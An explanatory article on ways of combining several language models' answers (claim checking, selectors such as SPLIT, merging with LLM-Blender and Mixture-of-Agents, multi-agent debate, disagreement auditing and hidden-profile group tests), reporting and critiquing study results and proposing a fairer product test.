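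In principle, testing individual claims can take far fewer checks than testing whole candidates. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six perfect checks identify the right one. Testing whole candidates one at a time would take 60 checks to pick the right one more than 95% of the time.

The gains in practice were small. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote 16 candidates for each medical image question, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B checked the claims:

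| Benchmark | Gain over a majority vote | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| VQA-Med | 0.26 points | −0.47 to 0.99 |
| PathVQA | 0.43 points | 0.05 to 0.81 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.58 points | 0.19 to 0.97 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.40 points | −0.15 to 0.95 |

Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the test questions to estimate how much to trust each kind of check. A fair baseline would also include the larger model answering the questions itself.

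Poor checks were part of the problem. The larger model's checks of individual claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.5 means that a check cannot tell good candidates from bad ones. Its judgments of whole answers did better, at 0.61 to 0.72. Another limit was that some questions had no correct candidate to select, including 706 of the 1,333 questions that the vote got wrong on MedXpertQA-MM.

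When a task has no reliable checker, agreement between different models is another possible signal, but shared errors weaken it. A developer can still measure how well any selector works by having people mark a sample of its choices. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses a small set of marked answers to estimate how often the model is right and how often the checker accepts right and wrong answers. It then predicts which combination of model, number of samples and amount of checking will do best within a budget. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

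The marked sample can also show that a checker makes results worse. With only one attempt at each bug on SWE-bench Verified, rejecting fixes that an AI checker rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected fixes were correct and there was no second attempt to use instead. SPLIT used no checker for one attempt, a lenient checker for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

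A couple who read three drafts of a wedding speech and choose one are also selecting an answer, and their own preference is the right scorer.

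## Merging answers and letting models debate

A couple who like the opening of one wedding speech and the ending of another can give both drafts to a model and ask for a new speech that combines them. A merged answer can be better than every draft that went into it, which is impossible with a vote or a selector. A debate can also produce something new, because the models revise their answers after reading one another's. Both methods risk replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

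### How merging works

1. Send the question to several models, or to one model several times.
2. Put the question and all the drafts into one prompt, with an instruction to write a single, better answer.
3. Return the new answer, or treat it as another draft and merge again.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take a dog on the 10:15 ferry. One draft answer is yes, if the dog is on a lead. Another is yes, with a £5 dog ticket. The third is no, because the 10:15 is a fast boat that does not carry dogs, though the 11:30 does. If the first two drafts are right, merging them helps because the passenger learns about both the lead and the ticket.

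If the third draft is right, a merging model that follows the majority will tell the passenger to take a lead and £5 to the wrong boat. A more careful model might recommend the 11:30, because only the third draft gives a reason, and add the lead and the fare. That answer would be more useful than any of the drafts.

A lot therefore depends on the model that writes the final answer. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, studied chains in which one model answers, a second checks the answer and a third writes the final version. When the first answer is wrong, the chance that the final one is wrong too is:

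σ(1 − B) + τB

Here B is the chance that the checker supplies the right answer, τ is the chance that the last model rejects that correction, and σ is the chance that it repeats the error when the checker misses it. If B is 90%, τ is 40% and σ is 95%, the error survives 46% of the time. Even a perfect checker would only lower this to 40%. In one comparison from tests with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching the last model changed the error rate by about 68 points. Shehata and Li also propose a general law that adding related models makes errors more certain, but they calculate a key multiplier in the law from the same results the law is supposed to explain.

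Merging answers can easily lose ideas that appear in only one draft. In *Why one AI is better than four* (2026), Azhar and Warren report that when they blended several models' answers, the result kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

### LLM-Blender and Mixture-of-Agents

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) describes an early system that both selects and merges answers. The test set had 5,000 instructions, each answered by 11 open models. Vicuna gave the best answer more often than any other model, but on only 21% of the instructions, so choosing the best answer to each instruction could do much better than always using Vicuna. A trained ranker compared the answers in pairs, and a small model merged the top three.

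ChatGPT then ranked the results. The merged answers had an average rank of 3.01, compared with 3.20 for the ranker's first choice and 3.90 for the best single model. Selecting the ranker's first choice therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement. The rest may partly reflect how the merging model was trained. It had learned from about 100,000 reference answers, over 90% of them written by ChatGPT or GPT-4, and ChatGPT also saw the reference answers when it judged.

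*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines answers without special training. Six open models each write a draft. Each of the six then reads all the drafts and writes a new answer, and one model merges these into the final version, so a single reply takes 13 model calls. Some of the researchers worked at Together AI, a company that hosts open models.

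The system won 65.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 requests with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. GPT-4o won 57.5%. Both figures are corrected for answer length. Without the correction, the system won 59.8%, while WizardLM, one of its six members, won 62.3%.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model can be good at drafting and poor at merging:

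| Model | Answering alone | Writing the drafts | Merging six models' drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| WizardLM | 51.3% | 63.8% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

Qwen1.5-110B merged the drafts for the middle column. WizardLM was the best of the three models on its own, but merging six models' drafts hardly improved on WizardLM's answers.

Wang and colleagues tried to show that variety helps by comparing six drafts from six models, which gave 61.3%, with six drafts from one model, which gave 56.7%. The single model was apparently Qwen1.5-110B, since its drafts also gave 56.7%. Drafts from WizardLM gave 63.8%, more than the six-model mixture.

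### Several drafts from the best model

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this by having Qwen1.5-110B merge either one draft from each of the six models or six drafts from WizardLM. The merged answers won 59.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the mixed drafts and 65.7% with the WizardLM drafts. A single WizardLM answer won 53.1%, so merging clearly helped on this test, but mixing in weaker models cut the gain by about half.

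Another experiment used three small models, each strongest at one of three tasks: general knowledge (MMLU), predicting the behaviour of short programs (CRUX) or competition maths (MATH). It compared 13 mixtures of their drafts with six drafts from the strongest model for each task.

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One answer from the best model | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
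| Best model's drafts, same merger as the mixtures | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Best model drafts and merges | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the best model. Merging added almost nothing on MATH, even when the best model wrote all the answers and merged them.

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 3.8 points over the best mixture, but that gain depends on knowing which task each question belongs to. The best single model for all three tasks would average 59.7% with six drafts, and two of the mixtures beat that by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Mixing is therefore reasonable when the questions vary widely and nobody can tell in advance which model suits them.

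To explain these results, Li and colleagues measured the quality and diversity of about 70 sets of drafts. Quality was the average accuracy of the models that wrote the drafts, and diversity was the effective number of different answers among them. They then fitted this equation for each task:

merged score = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

They put quality and diversity on a common scale, so that one unit of either is one standard deviation.

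| Task | Gain per unit of quality (α) | Gain per unit of diversity (β) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| CRUX | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| MATH | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |

Quality and diversity both improve the merged score, but quality helps more. Raising diversity by one unit while lowering quality by one unit would reduce the score by about 3 points on CRUX and less than 1 point on MMLU. The equation accounts for roughly 70% to 77% of the variation in merged scores, so it is useful but approximate.

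It also suggests that a second model should help if it is about as good as the first. The evidence is mixed. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B had nearly equal scores on MMLU, but combining three drafts from each gave 70.7%, slightly below the 71.3% from combining six Llama drafts. Another test started with 30 merged drafts from Qwen2-7B. Adding Llama's drafts raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding drafts from a model 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5.

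### How a debate works

Researchers call the participants in a debate agents, even when they have no tools and are all copies of one model.

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. The harness shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer.
4. The harness repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, or until the agents agree.
5. A vote or a judge decides the final answer.

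*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two copies of ChatGPT calculate the number of gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595 and the other answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy fixed the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 after another exchange.

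With three copies and two rounds, debate did better than every alternative that Du and colleagues tried:

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---:|---:|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent reviewing its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

In some cases all the agents started with wrong answers and still ended with the right one, which a vote cannot do. But debate's four-point lead over voting in school maths is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be luck. The lead in arithmetic is more convincing, at about two and a half standard errors. Debate also used six answers per question, while the vote used only three.

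The agents tended to agree with one another too readily. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### How much of the gain comes from the vote

Most debates end in a vote, so a debate can beat a single answer even if the discussion contributes nothing. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by counting the votes of five agents before any discussion. They used two small models on seven tests and averaged the results:

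| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| A central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting alone did best for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and a two-round debate came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%, the reverse of what Du and colleagues found. On the other six tests, both methods averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points with arithmetic excluded. These results suggest that discussion added little or nothing for these models, but they don't show that it always does harm.

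Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks each one with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose each agent starts with a weight of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, giving it a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of five agents answer correctly. If each answer adds 1 to its weight, the average weights become 9 and 6, which is still 60%. A debate may drift towards either answer, but an agent's expected accuracy stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

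The calculation assumes that agents count the answers and ignore the reasons for them. If sound arguments persuaded agents more often than faulty ones, debate would raise accuracy. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, so sound arguments seem to have had little advantage. The discussion probably also made the answers more alike, so the final vote would include fewer independent opinions.

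Choi and colleagues then tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. When they stopped agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, but this method requires knowing the correct answer. A practical version let agents keep any answer that matched the majority. It reached 76.3% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below a vote without debate.

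### Debate against one careful answer

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five debate methods with a single answer from a model told to think step by step. Each method was tested with four models on nine benchmarks, which gives 36 comparisons. No debate method was significantly better than the single answer in more than 20% of its comparisons, although each used about six model calls per question. Self-consistency usually did better than both debate and the single answer, with about the same amount of computation as debate.

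The older positive results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found that with GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a direct answer without step-by-step reasoning in 34 of 45 cases. The original debate method also lacked a step-by-step instruction, and adding one improved it, so part of its deficit came from the prompt.

Looking at individual questions, the researchers found that some debate methods corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong. In one debate, three agents had to name the feeling of having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer although no agent had offered new evidence.

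Mixing models improved the debates. When each agent's reply came at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama3.1-70B, the original debate method averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for debates using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for debates using only Llama. Zhang and colleagues also compared the mixed debate with the two models' average score for one step-by-step answer, which was 72.5%. That baseline is weak because a single such answer from GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0%, about the same as the mixed debate.

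How a debate's final answer is chosen also matters. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting worked better on reasoning tasks, improving results by 13.2%, while requiring the agents to reach a consensus worked better on knowledge tasks, improving results by 2.8%.

### Checking the points of disagreement

A vote ignores the reasoning behind each answer, and a judge that reads several long solutions may miss the step that matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present a method called AgentAuditor that looks only at the places where solutions diverge:

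1. Split each agent's solution into short steps.
2. Combine steps that mean the same thing, so that the solutions form a tree with shared beginnings and separate branches.
3. At each split, show an auditing model the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch.
4. Follow the branch with the better evidence until it reaches an answer.

In a problem about pizza, the auditor rejected one branch for mixing up quantities for pizzas of different sizes. It rejected another for counting a person called Kate, though nothing in the question justified including her. The remaining branch led to the right answer, which only a minority of the agents had given.

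AgentAuditor replaced the final vote in four multi-agent systems, one of them a debate. Over four benchmarks, it scored about 3.2 points higher than the vote on average, and its largest gain was 5.7 points. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, it recovered the right answer 65% of the time. It also overturned about 3% of correct majority answers. At those rates, it helps if there is at least one recoverable error for every 24 questions the majority gets right.

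The auditor used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read the full solutions. A vote needs no extra tokens or training, whereas Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on disagreements where the correct answer was known. They tested only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On school maths, the strongest of these already scored above 92% and gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points. The method also cannot help when every agent makes the same mistake.

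### When each agent knows something different

In the debates so far, every agent had the same information. Agents that search different websites or read different files may each find something that the others need. Psychologists study this situation in groups of people with a test called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, while the facts that favour the right one are spread among the members.

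Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All four know the first flat is cheaper and brighter. Only one agent knows it has damp, only another knows the roof needs replacing, and only a third knows a motorway will soon run past it. The group can choose correctly only if these agents mention what they know and the others take it seriously.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four Claude agents discussed decisions about hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted between two options. Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each Claude model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

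| | Better option chosen |
|---|---:|
| Groups, most models | 17% to 36% |
| Groups, Claude Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |

If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get a majority 31% of the time, so for most models the discussion helped little or not at all. The agents could clearly interpret the evidence, since one agent with all of it was nearly always right. Anthropic compares the result with research on people, who often fail to mention facts that only they know, or drop them once the group seems to agree. Performance rose with the models' general ability, but Anthropic does not explain why Mythos 5 did so much better than the rest.

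*HiddenBench* (2025) found a similar gap with 65 tasks and 15 models. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with complete information.

These results suggest that when agents gather different information, a harness could skip the discussion, have each agent list its facts, and let one model decide from the full list. This works only if the agents list the facts that matter and the combined list is short enough for the model to use.

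### What a test of a product would need

In Microsoft's Critique mode, Claude revises a report written by a GPT model. Microsoft's evidence for the mode is a 7-point lead over a different product with its own harness, so this comparison does not show how much Claude's revision contributed.

A more informative test would keep the search tools and the tasks the same and change only the models:

| First draft | Revision | What comparing it with Critique would show |
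|---|---|---|
| GPT | None | Whether Claude's revision helps |
| GPT | GPT | Whether a different reviser is better than a second pass by the same model |
| Claude | None | Whether Claude alone would do as well |
| Claude | Claude | Whether the mixture beats Claude used twice |

The second and fourth rows matter most because those systems also make two passes. Their budgets should match as well. The tasks should resemble the customer's work and come from people who had no part in building the product.

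The differences may be smaller than 7 points. If their standard error were 1.9 points, as in Microsoft's result, 100 tasks would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 300 tasks.

Human markers should also count the errors Claude removed and the correct statements it removed or changed in a sample of the revisions. The overall score could improve even if Claude removed a fact that a particular customer needed.
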